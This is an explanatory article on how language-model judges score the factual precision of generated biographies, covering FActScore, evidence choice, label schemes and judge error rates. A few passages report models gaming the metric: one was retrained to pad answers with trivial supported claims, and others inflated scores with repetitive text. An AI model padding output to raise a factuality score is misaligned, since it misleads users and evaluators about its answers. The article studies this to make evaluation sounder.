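# Language-model judges of factual correctness in generated biographies, and the limits of judging from evidence

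## How a generated biography is checked claim by claim

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write more text. When asked for a person's biography, it usually produces several fluent paragraphs, which may contain false statements. To find out how many, researchers break the text into short claims, look up evidence about the person, and decide whether the evidence supports each claim. The share of supported claims is the text's factual precision.

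At first, people judged each claim by hand, but that costs too much to repeat for every new model, so a second language model now gives most of the verdicts. The model that writes the biography is called the subject model, and the one that gives the verdicts is called the judge. The reliability of the score therefore depends on the judge and the evidence it reads.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave the procedure its present form in a test called FActScore. They set out the steps, had people apply them to the output of three commercial systems, and then built automatic judges to do the same work. Later tests have changed the evidence, the labels and the judge, but mostly keep the same sequence of steps.

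### Why biographies

Min and colleagues chose biographies largely for practical reasons. Facts about a life tend to be specific (a birth date, a post, a prize), so two careful readers of the same encyclopedia article will mostly agree on whether it supports a claim. They would agree much less on whether a novel is important. Min and colleagues also wanted a source that covers most of its subjects and seldom contradicts itself, and English Wikipedia comes reasonably close for people.

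Biographies also let a tester see how a model does as its subjects get more obscure, because the same wording works for a head of state or a minor league pitcher. Min and colleagues took people with a Wikipedia article and sorted them into five bands of prominence, using the larger of two counts: mentions in Wikipedia and page views of the person's own article. The lowest band ends at 100 and the highest starts at 100,000. They crossed the bands with four world regions to make 20 groups, then sampled evenly across the groups to get 183 people. An average over these people therefore gives very obscure names as much weight as very famous ones, which is probably not the mix that users ask about.

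Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, and Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, both asked newer models about the same 183 people.

### From text to score

FActScore prompts the model with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name, and passes the response to the next step unedited. It excludes prompts that the model declines to answer.

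The biography is next split into claims, because a single sentence can contain both true and false information. Goren and colleagues give the example of a sentence calling Amelia Earhart an American aviator born on July 24, 1897. A model could easily get the date wrong but her nationality and occupation right. In the 2023 data, ChatGPT's sentences carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Min and colleagues used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to make a first split. Human annotators then corrected it, dividing its claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, so a text has no single natural list of claims. Automatic splitters can also extract things that aren't claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a biography of the singer Mindy Smith from which VeriScore, a successor to FActScore,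 extracted bare song titles and labelled them supported, although a title alone asserts nothing that could be true or false.

The FActScore annotators used English Wikipedia as evidence, while other tests search the web. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), which had models write whole encyclopedias from memory, searched using only the subject's name so that an article's wording could not influence which evidence was retrieved. But a name does not always identify one person. The journalist Bill Adair found two articles about himself in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, and one said he had spent 19 years in minor league baseball. It had merged him with a ballplayer of the same name who died in 2002 (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). A judge given the ballplayer's page as evidence would accept all the baseball claims.

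The judge then receives the evidence and a claim, and is told to decide only whether the evidence supports the claim. This makes it an evidence-conditional judge, which should ignore whatever it learned about the person in training. The human annotators of 2023 labelled each claim supported, not supported or irrelevant. "Irrelevant" covered claims that had nothing to do with the person and claims that depended on an earlier, unsupported one. For example, if an actress never appeared in a certain show, the further claim that it is a TV show is irrelevant to her biography. Several later tests, including LLMpedia, divide "not supported" into claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts.

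The last step is an average. For one biography,

factual precision = number of supported claims ÷ number of all claims

and a model's score is the mean of this figure over the prompts it answered. Every biography has the same weight, long or short. So does every claim within a biography, which means that an invented prize costs no more than a wrong month. Min and colleagues are open about what the formula assumes: that support is beyond debate, that claims matter equally, and that passages in the source do not conflict or overlap.

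An invented example shows the arithmetic. Mira Kovalenko does not exist, and this is all the evidence about her:

> Mira Kovalenko (3 March 1921 – 1998) was a Ukrainian chemist. She taught at Kharkiv University from 1950 and shared a state prize in 1964.

Suppose that a subject model's biography of her yields six claims:

1. She was born on 3 March 1921.
2. She was a chemist.
3. She began teaching at Kharkiv in 1950.
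4. She was the sole winner of a state prize in 1964.
5. She had two daughters.
6. She died in Kyiv in 1998.

A strict judge accepts only the first three claims. Claim 4 contradicts the evidence because she shared the prize. Claim 5 is unsupported because the evidence contains nothing about children, and claim 6 is not fully supported because the evidence gives the year of her death but not the place. The biography therefore scores three out of six, or 50%. A more generous judge might accept claim 4 because the prize and the year match, and claim 6 because the year matches, which would raise the score to 83%. The score also depends on how the splitter divides the text. If it had split claim 6 in two, the strict judge would have accepted "died in 1998" but not "died in Kyiv", and the score would have been four out of seven, or 57%.

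The formula does not penalize omissions. If the model had written only that Kovalenko was a chemist, it would have scored 100%. Min and colleagues give the example of a text on Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. The score also ignores refusals, because it is averaged only over the prompts the model answered. A model that makes fewer claims or refuses more prompts can therefore outscore a more informative one. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims beside the score.

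Checking each claim in a biography doesn't measure recall, the share of the facts a good biography ought to contain that are actually there. Jafari and colleagues measure recall by extracting reference facts from retrieved documents, having a model rate each fact for relevance and importance, and checking which of them appear in the text. This requires a person or a model to decide what the biography ought to contain. Precision was adopted first, probably in good part because it doesn't require that decision.

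### What human checkers found in 2023

The three systems were InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, the last of which combined a language model with web search. Freelance fact-checkers labelled the claims at a cost of about $4 per biography. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 26 for InstructGPT to 41 for PerplexityAI. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

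These scores depend on how refusals and irrelevant claims are counted. ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts and PerplexityAI 9%; if a refusal counted as zero, they would have scored 50.0% and 64.9%. Irrelevant claims are included in the denominator, and PerplexityAI made many of them because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Excluding them would raise PerplexityAI's score to roughly 85% and ChatGPT's to roughly 65%. Neither change would alter the ranking of the three systems.

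Scores fell steeply for rarer people, with ChatGPT dropping from 80% on the most prominent band to 16% on the least. Even with search, PerplexityAI's precision halved as its subjects became rarer. Claims late in a biography also scored lower than early ones. Min and colleagues suggest that a biography tends to open with facts that recur often in the training data, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

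A review of 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims examined why a system with a search engine did so badly. In a third of them, a word, date or name directly contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. For example, one claim said the pitcher Eric Hacker was named his league's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia lists him as Pitcher of the Week. In three of the 30, the annotators had mislabeled the claim. Automatic judges are scored against human labels like these, so some of their apparent errors may be annotators' mistakes.

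Two people labelled a tenth of the data independently. Their labels matched for 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. Carelessness explained about a fifth of the disagreements. Min and colleagues attributed 70% to claims that were open to debate, such as whether Chadwick Boseman was "a producer" if he had produced one music video.

### Measuring a judge's mistakes

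A judge makes a false acceptance when it accepts a claim that the evidence does not support, and a false rejection when it rejects a claim that the evidence does support. Kovalenko's generous judge made two false acceptances and no false rejections, so its score was too high.

Simple agreement with a human is harder to read than it looks, because two raters will agree part of the time by luck, and more often when one label dominates. If both mark nine claims in ten as supported, completely at random, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance-corrected agreement takes this out:

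(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For both Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own mix of labels, while Scott's pi estimates it from the two raters' pooled labels.

| Measure | What it counts | Generous judge on Kovalenko |
| --- | --- | --- |
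| False acceptance rate | unsupported claims that the judge accepts | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| False rejection rate | supported claims that the judge rejects | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Raw agreement | verdicts that match the strict ones | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.33 |

The strict judge accepts half of the claims and the generous one accepts five sixths, so they would agree half of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or about 0.33, and Scott's pi is 0.25. By either measure, 67% agreement is rather poor.

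The 88 to 96% agreement in the 2023 study is not corrected for chance. The published label shares allow a rough correction, assuming that the tenth of the data labelled twice resembles the rest and that a match means the same choice among all three labels. Scott's pi is then about 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI. Agreement is still decent, but the gap between the systems is wider. Most of PerplexityAI's claims were supported, so more of the agreement on them would be expected by chance.

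A judge can also reach the right score with the wrong verdicts. If it accepted the claim about Kovalenko's sole prize and rejected the claim that she was a chemist, it would still report the correct score of 50%, with two of its six verdicts wrong. Min and colleagues therefore measured two things separately: the gap between the judge's overall score and the human one, and how accurately the judge identified individual unsupported claims. The judge that did best on one measure did not always do best on the other. Errors that cancel out are tolerable when ranking models, but an editor needs correct individual verdicts to know which sentence to fix.

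For a sense of how a more recent judge does, Goren and colleagues compared theirs, a model that runs its own Wikipedia searches, with 500 hand-labelled statements. They report a precision of 0.922 and a recall of 0.905. If "supported" is the positive class, about 8% of the statements that the judge accepted were unsupported, and it turned down about 10% of those it should have accepted. (The 8% is a share of acceptances. The false acceptance rate in the table is a share of unsupported claims, and could be a good deal higher.)

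### How newer models score

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 seldom use the 2023 set-up, so the results can't be compared directly. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes the closest successor, a test of 500 FActScore biography questions on a model with web search. xAI counts claims with major or minor errors, so a lower score is better. VentureBeat reported a score of 2.97%, down from 9.89% for earlier versions.

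Treating the 3% error rate as a factual precision of 97% and comparing it with PerplexityAI's 71.5% would overstate the progress, perhaps by a lot, because a claim that no source mentions is unsupported but may not count as an error. About 12% of PerplexityAI's claims were labeled "not supported" (the others that lowered its score were irrelevant). In the sample of 30 such claims, about 43% contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia outright, which suggests that roughly 5% of all its claims did. Comparing 5% with 3% is likely fairer, although thirty claims are a small sample and the two figures involve different people and different checkers.

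In *PolitNuggets*, Zhu (2026) gave search agents the harder task of reconstructing the careers of 400 politicians, and scored them on facts that Wikipedia does not have. An event counts as correct if the role, organisation and years match. The two best systems, Gemini Deep Research and an agent running Grok 4 Fast, reached a precision of 0.87 to 0.91 but a recall of only 0.58 to 0.70. They left out far more than they made up, which could not be seen from precision alone. Precision fell to between 0.57 and 0.60 when Zhu also required the right months and the exact official title.

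Models that write from memory do worse, and their results vary more. Goren and colleagues summarise performance on the 183 biographies as the area under a curve that plots the share of unsupported claims as the less certain claims are removed. Lower is better, and the number is not a precision score. GPT-5.2 scored 11.6 and the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 71.0.

Saeed and Razniewski audited encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini had written from memory on all kinds of subjects, not only people. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and could not settle the other 30.5%. The model began with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and worked outwards through the links in its own articles. A follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), reports that the supported share was 94.0% one link from the start and 56.0% six links away. This resembles the drop for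 rarer people in 2023, except that the share of claims Wikipedia could not settle grew, while the refuted share never rose above 2%. The judge was a small model. A human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts and agreed with at most 24 of the 33 that were "refuted", and with around 90% of those with the other two labels.

Changing the evidence can move a score as much as changing the model. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rechecked biography claims against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produce long answers, because Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims the web had supported. Jafari and colleagues, who verified claims against a limited set of retrieved documents, got precision scores of 6 to 14% on FActScore's 183 people. GPT-4o-mini scored 13.3% in their test, while the older ChatGPT had scored 58.3% in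 2023. The retrieved documents probably did not cover most of what GPT-4o-mini wrote, since the newer model is unlikely to be four times worse.

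## Why "supported by the evidence" does not mean "true"

A true claim stays true if a tester checks it against fewer documents, but it can stop being supported. "Supported" describes how a claim relates to a particular text, and "true" describes how it relates to the world. With a good encyclopedia as evidence the two mostly coincide, but each can occur without the other. People in Min and colleagues' 2023 data provide a case of each combination:

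| | True | False |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Supported** | The fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2020. Wikipedia gives this date. | The film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for first-time directors. A sentence in Wikipedia supports this, but he won only one. |
| **Not supported** | Hibo Wardere published a memoir called *Cut*. Google Books lists it, but Wikipedia did not mention it. | Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25, 2023. Wikipedia contradicts this. |

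The verdict on the Nadiadwala claim depends on which passage the judge receives. PerplexityAI had repeated a Wikipedia sentence almost word for word, but a table in Wikipedia correctly shows a single award, and the news article cited for the sentence does not support it. The human annotators labelled the claim unsupported. Under its instructions, a judge that received only the Wikipedia sentence should accept the claim.

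### Why testers check support

Some earlier researchers treated factual precision as agreement with a single global truth. Min and colleagues instead asked whether a source that readers would trust supports a claim. Fact-checking researchers already worked this way, in a field where sources conflict fairly often.

Whether an article supports a claim is easier to check than whether the claim is true. Two people with the same article and claim can compare verdicts and point to the sentences they relied on. To judge whether the claim is true, they first have to agree on where to look for evidence and when to stop looking.

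This works only if the source is consistent. Wikipedia's text gives 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See, but a table gives 2008, so a judge could reasonably accept either. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to look for mistakes in the encyclopedia itself. Its system, CLAIRE, searches English Wikipedia for facts that contradict each other, and a browser extension shows likely contradictions to visitors. Someone then has to consult the original sources to find out which version is wrong, which a judge of support never does.

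### When the evidence is silent

Of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims that Min and colleagues reviewed, 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia, while others were about things Wikipedia didn't mention. Three of the contradictions took some reasoning to see. One claim, for example, was that King James II was the grandfather of the politician William Waldegrave, when he was the grandfather of the first Earl Waldegrave.

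In seven more cases, no sentence contradicted the claim. The annotators read a whole page, did not find the fact, and concluded that the page would have included it if it were true. One of these claims was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). Her article does not mention the film, nor does the film's article mention her. Articles on actors usually list their notable films, so the omission is decent evidence against the claim. Another claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. Many people give to charity without their biographers recording it, so the omission is very little evidence against this claim. Min and colleagues call both cases "page-level contradiction", which seems too strong for the second.

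Of the other ten claims, five were matters of opinion, such as a journalist's praise of Chadwick Boseman that PerplexityAI had presented as fact. One was irrelevant, one was the Nadiadwala claim, and the annotators had mislabelled the remaining three.

Whether the evidence covers a claim also depends on which page the checker reads. One of the annotators' three mistakes concerned Zamfir Arbore, who worked for the newspaper *Românul*. His own article does not mention the newspaper, although the newspaper's article mentions him. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The biography correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore rejected the claim because Flaherty's page does not name the film's director.

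A claim that Wikipedia doesn't support may still be true. Min and colleagues took 30 such claims from ChatGPT, all about people in the two least prominent bands, and checked them against the whole web. Three had support there, including the one about Wardere's memoir. Min and colleagues concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information about people. But with only 30 claims checked, the real share with support on the web could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 27%.

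*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) suggests a higher figure. Its base model, the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made about 28 claims per biography. Web search supported 12.0 of them, and the person's Wikipedia article supported 5.5. Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web, so the web supported roughly 29% of the claims that Wikipedia did not. Part of this gap is probably judge error, since human annotators confirmed only 78% of the Wikipedia rejections on which they agreed with each other. Part is probably padding, such as descriptions of what people in a profession do, which an article about one person rarely includes. The choice of evidence also affected the ranking. Two retrained versions of the model scored below the original on web evidence and above it on Wikipedia.

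### Two, three or four verdicts

If the only labels are "supported" and "not supported", a true claim that the evidence omits gets the same label as a false one. In Saeed and Razniewski's audit, a two-way scheme would have labelled nearly 32% of the claims "not supported". Many readers would have taken that for an error rate, although Wikipedia refuted very few of them.

A third label can separate contradicted claims from claims the evidence doesn't address, but designers disagree on what it should cover. *ElementCheck* (2026), which checks claims against Google results, uses "support", "refute" and "not enough evidence", and applies the last when the results are silent. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) likewise separates "contradicted" from "not supported". *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) also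 uses three labels but puts silence under "refute", because it places the burden of proof on the claim. "Refute" here means that the evidence gives no warrant for accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. "Uncertain" is for relevant evidence that doesn't settle the matter. The claim about Mira Kovalenko's two daughters would therefore be labelled "refute" under this scheme and "not enough evidence" under *ElementCheck*'s, so the two schemes' refutation rates can't be compared.

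Claims that the evidence only partly supports are a separate problem. Min and colleagues decided against a label for partial support because its definition may be subjective, which can lower agreement. Splitting the text into small claims leaves fewer of them partly right, but even a date can have the right year and the wrong day. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), which compares a whole answer with a reference answer, includes a "partially supported" label.

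In Zhu's test on politicians, the judge labels a biographical fact "true" if the evidence fully supports it, "likely true" if the evidence partially supports it, "uncertain" if the evidence is unclear, and "false" if the evidence contradicts it. These labels again confuse support with truth. Suppose the evidence confirms that a politician was a minister but does not give the years. The claim that she served from 1990 to 1994 is partially supported, so the judge would label it "likely true", even though the years could easily be invented and nothing in the evidence makes them likely.

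*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses its fourth label for conflicting evidence, and adds rules that a program applies after the judge has answered. A "supported" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge rated as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. The judge must also report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. If it rated some passages as supporting the claim and others as opposing it, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". For a claim about what somebody said or wrote, a second model call checks that the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and the time. Any verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information". The first three rules catch inconsistent answers, but a judge that confidently misreads a passage will still pass them.

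| Scheme | Labels | If the evidence is silent | If it covers only part of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Min and colleagues | supported, not supported, irrelevant | not supported | no separate label; claims are split small to avoid this |
| *ElementCheck* | support, refute, not enough evidence | not enough evidence | not enough evidence |
| *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* | support, refute, uncertain | refute | uncertain, if the rest stays unresolved |
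| Zhu | true, likely true, uncertain, false | uncertain | likely true |
| *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* | supported, refuted, not enough information, conflicting evidence | not enough information | not enough information |

### Where careful readers disagree

No set of labels can settle whether a loosely worded claim matches its evidence. Min and colleagues attributed 70% of disagreements to debatable claims. In 21% of all disagreements the claim allowed different interpretations, and in another 21% it was subjective. In 16% the evidence made the claim very likely without stating it, and in 11% the verdict depended on how strict the reader was. Contradictions within Wikipedia and confusion between people with the same name each caused a further 5% of all disagreements.

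Whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor is open to interpretation. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, and people widely credit him with the metal detector, but Alexander Graham Bell had built one decades earlier and Fischer commercialised it. Strictness mattered in judging a claim that a building was the first in Edmonton with LEED certification, an environmental standard. According to Wikipedia, it was the city's first project to reach LEED Gold, one level of that standard.

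More evidence doesn't seem to help much with claims like these. Zhao and colleagues let three annotators use the whole internet to check 786 claims from biographies, and all three agreed on 685. Of 50 disagreements they reviewed, 35% were due to strictness, 26% to subjective wording, 15% to interpretation, and only 24% to mistakes. One of the claims was that Ramesses III established the stability of Egypt. He defended the country against its enemies, but its economy was under strain, and more searching won't settle whether that counts as stability.

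### Adding a web search

More evidence helps when a claim is clear and Wikipedia merely omits it. Zhao and colleagues built a two-stage judge, BAFE, for such claims. It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support the claim, a language model rewrites the claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. BAFE then runs one Google search and gives a judge the titles and snippets of the top five results. A claim that fails both stages counts as an error.

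The majority verdict of the three annotators served as the standard. BAFE agreed with it on 89.31% of the claims, FActScore on 69.97%, and SAFE, a 2024 method that runs five Google searches per claim, on 84.48%. BAFE cost about 7 cents and took 7 minutes per biography. SAFE cost 49 cents and took 29 minutes, while FActScore cost 2 cents and took under a minute.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAFE did worse partly because search snippets lack context. SAFE rejected a claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia article describes a long stage career, but this wasn't clear from any of the snippets SAFE retrieved.

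FActScore's 70% agreement understates how well it does its intended job. It was designed to match annotators who could use only Wikipedia, but here its verdicts were compared with those of people who could look anywhere. Much of the shortfall comes from the difference between "Wikipedia supports this" and "this is true, as far as anyone can find out online". The 786 claims also came from only 18 biographies, so the effective sample is smaller than 786, and the percentages include agreement by chance.

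BAFE's second stage can only change a rejection into an acceptance. It recovers true claims that Wikipedia omits but never re-examines claims that Wikipedia wrongly supports. The first stage would accept the Nadiadwala claim if the judge relied on the mistaken sentence.

### True claims about two different people

A biography can mislead even when every claim in it is true of somebody. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley written by the model Llama-13b-chat. It says that he was born on February 19, 1936, swam for the University of Michigan, won an Olympic medal, and died on December 16, 1970 at Stanford University Hospital. The swimmer lived until 2022. The man who died in 1970 was a football coach of the same name, born in 1894. One of the two men's Wikipedia pages supports each claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100%,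 but a reader would conclude that an Olympic swimmer had died at 34.

Chiang and Lee's remedy, D-FActScore, first groups the claims by the person they would seem to describe to a reader who knows nothing else. It then links each group to the Wikipedia page that fits best and checks the whole group against that page alone. Hanley's claims form one group. If that group is linked to the swimmer's page, the date and place of death are no longer supported. A text that made clear there were two Hanleys would produce two groups, and all the claims could pass. In another case, the score for a biography of John Hemming that mixed three people fell from 100% to 71%.

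To measure how common this is, they collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for more than one subject. They gave each model five retrieved passages, often about different people, and asked it for a biography. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models, and an automatic version of the test scored the same texts.

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | D-FActScore, automatic |
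| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% |

Tulu and Llama swap ranks between the two human scores. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raises its FActScore, but its texts drew on an average of 1.7 people and nearly always read as if they were about one. ChatGPT's texts drew on an average of 2.3 people and presented them as 2.2. These gaps would presumably be much smaller for a normal sample of names, since Chiang and Lee deliberately picked ambiguous ones.

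Unlike FActScore, the remedy requires a judgement of how many people a text appears to describe. Chiang and Lee call this judgement "somewhat subjective", although their annotators agreed well on it. For this, the automatic version uses GPT-3.5, which came within 0.1 of the human average for every model. Even so, the automatic scores are 4 to 8 points too high. The step that checks the claims is the more likely cause, because Min and colleagues had also found that ChatGPT accepted too many claims there.

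D-FActScore still cannot detect a false connection between true facts. Chiang and Lee give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts would pass, and a biography that gave an invented reason for a real resignation could pass in the same way.

### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can also raise its score by leaving out anything it might get wrong, and to some extent this happens without any intent to cheat. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, BAFE measured a precision of 94.5% at about 100 words and 90.5% at 500 words. Their experiments suggest that in longer biographies the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and starts adding less certain ones.

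Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, took this to an extreme. ChatGPT's ordinary biography of the footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5%. They then asked for something obviously true about Rami, repeated several times in different words. The resulting text, which described him as a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league, scored 100%.

Their remedy, also called CORE, selects which claims to count before the judge sees them. It begins with a list of "bleached" claims that would hold for almost anyone with a biography, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. Each claim from the text then gets a weight:

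weight = −log P(claim | bleached claims)

P is the probability, estimated by a small language model, that the claim is true given the bleached claims. The weight is near zero for a claim anyone could have guessed and high for a surprising one. Claims that follow from the bleached list get a slightly negative weight and drop out. CORE picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim follows from another. It also requires enough of the chosen claims to be faithful to the original text, because splitters sometimes distort it.

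Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with nine claims about Rami. Eight are variations of the claim that he is a footballer, and the ninth is the false claim that he is a center-forward. Without CORE, eight of the nine pass, for a score of 89%. CORE keeps only four claims, including the false one, so the score drops to 75%.

For a larger test they trained two models, Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2, to write biographies full of trivial or repeated claims:

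| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without CORE, GPT-2's output scores 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, even though it contains almost no information. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues took normal biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but never with CORE.

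CORE clearly works against this kind of padding, but it is harder to tell whether it scores ordinary text fairly. Ordinary biographies lost about 4 points, and ordinary answers to medical questions, scored with SAFE, lost 12. Jiang and colleagues did not use human scores as a standard, because they consider reliable ones hard to get, so nobody knows how many of the discarded claims should have been discarded. The score also depends on the bleached list, which a user can write or a language model can generate. "She was a chemist" is trivial if everyone in the sample is a chemist, and quite informative otherwise.

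Models also pad their answers without being asked to. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained a model with FactGRPO, a method that rewards supported claims. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model answered that it had no information on him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate. The factual part of the reward scored this answer 0.93 out of 1. Excluding one version that answered in a few words, supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, depending on the model. VeriScore also counted repeated claims, giving one biography credit twice for calling Jessie Mae Brown Beavers a community leader.

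Zhao and colleagues left a relevance check out of BAFE because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the responses they studied, and because earlier work had found that such checks discard relevant claims. The newer results suggest that they underestimated padding, at least for small models with little information about the people they describe. In the 2026 study, using a language model to filter out irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 points for the models that wrote at length. But the filter also discarded relevant claims, as Zhao and colleagues had feared. When two human annotators reviewed a sample of its decisions, their shared verdicts matched the filter's for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Padding therefore probably inflated the scores by less than the filter suggests.

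## What the judge reads: its memory, retrieved passages or a cited source

A memory-based judge receives only the claim, so it relies on what it learned in training. An evidence-conditional judge also receives text, such as passages that a search program retrieved from Wikipedia, or the source that the subject model cited. The same model can judge in any of these ways, and its verdict on a claim may change from one to another.

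### How a prompt becomes a verdict

The simplest prompt is the claim followed by a question. A memory-based judge in the style of FActScore would read only "Mira Kovalenko died in Kyiv in 1998. True or False?" A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so a program can compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" without waiting for a written answer. If "True" gets 0.30 and "False" gets 0.20, the claim counts as supported, even though other words got half of the probability. Companies that sell access to a model don't always reveal these probabilities, so for models like ChatGPT, Min and colleagues let the judge write an answer and looked for "True" or "False" in it.

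This prompt does not allow the answer "I don't know", so a memory-based judge still has to choose when the person was not in its training data, and its choice depends on how plausible the claim sounds.

With retrieval, a search finds passages for the judge to read before it answers. Min and colleagues split an April 2023 copy of English Wikipedia into passages of up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each claim, a search model selected the five passages from the person's article that best matched it. The judge then received these passages, followed by the claim and the same question. Checking a citation needs no search, because the judge is given the passage that the subject model cited.

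They also tried turning each claim into a question and comparing the judge's answer with the expected one, but this nearly always worked less well. For example, the model turned the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect into a question about what his job is. The judge answered "Vice President", which was also correct but did not match "Architect", so the claim failed the check.

### FActScore's judges in 2023

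Min and colleagues compared ChatGPT as a judge with Inst-LLAMA, a small version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Each model judged the human-labelled biographies from memory and then with retrieval. A third set-up added a check that hid each word of the claim in turn and used a separate model to estimate, from reference text, how likely that word was. If the average likelihood was too low, the claim failed, whatever the judge's answer.

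In the table below, the first number in each cell is the estimated factual precision. The second is the F1 score for spotting unsupported claims, on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of the judge's rejections that were right and R is the share of unsupported claims it caught.

| Judge | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
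| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT, memory | 82.1 / 40.0 | 90.1 / 25.4 | 74.8 / 25.4 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 47.6 / 87.5 | 65.1 / 80.2 | 72.3 / 65.8 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval and word check | 37.3 / 86.6 | 53.6 / 77.8 | 62.8 / 60.8 |
| Inst-LLAMA, memory | 49.6 / 61.2 | 50.5 / 52.2 | 36.8 / 31.4 |
| Inst-LLAMA, retrieval | 56.6 / 78.7 | 75.4 / 61.9 | 71.6 / 51.1 |
| Inst-LLAMA, retrieval and word check | 41.1 / 83.2 | 58.7 / 70.5 | 61.6 / 53.3 |

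When ChatGPT judged from memory, it accepted most claims. It also ranked its own biographies above PerplexityAI's, which people had found considerably more accurate. Favouring its own text can't be the main explanation, because it overestimated InstructGPT's accuracy by even more than its own. On PerplexityAI's biographies, its F1 was only 25.4, although its estimate of their overall accuracy was just 3.3 points too high. Rejecting every claim would have scored 30.9 on those biographies, and would also have scored higher than ChatGPT did from memory on the other two systems, with 71.4 and 58.3.

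Retrieval fixed most of these problems. ChatGPT's overestimates fell to 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points, it ranked the three systems correctly, and its F1 more than doubled on each. It was also the best judge of single claims for all three systems. But Inst-LLAMA with the word check came closer to the human totals for the biographies by InstructGPT and ChatGPT, missing them by only 1.4 and 0.4 points.

A judge that gets more individual claims wrong can still give a better estimate of the overall share of supported claims if its errors cancel out. A rough reconstruction from the published figures for InstructGPT's biographies, where a little over half of the claims were unsupported, shows this. ChatGPT with retrieval misjudged about 13 claims in 100. It accepted about nine unsupported claims and rejected about four supported ones, so its estimate of the supported share was about five points too high.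 Inst-LLAMA with the word check misjudged about 19 in 100, but its roughly nine false acceptances and ten false rejections nearly cancelled out.

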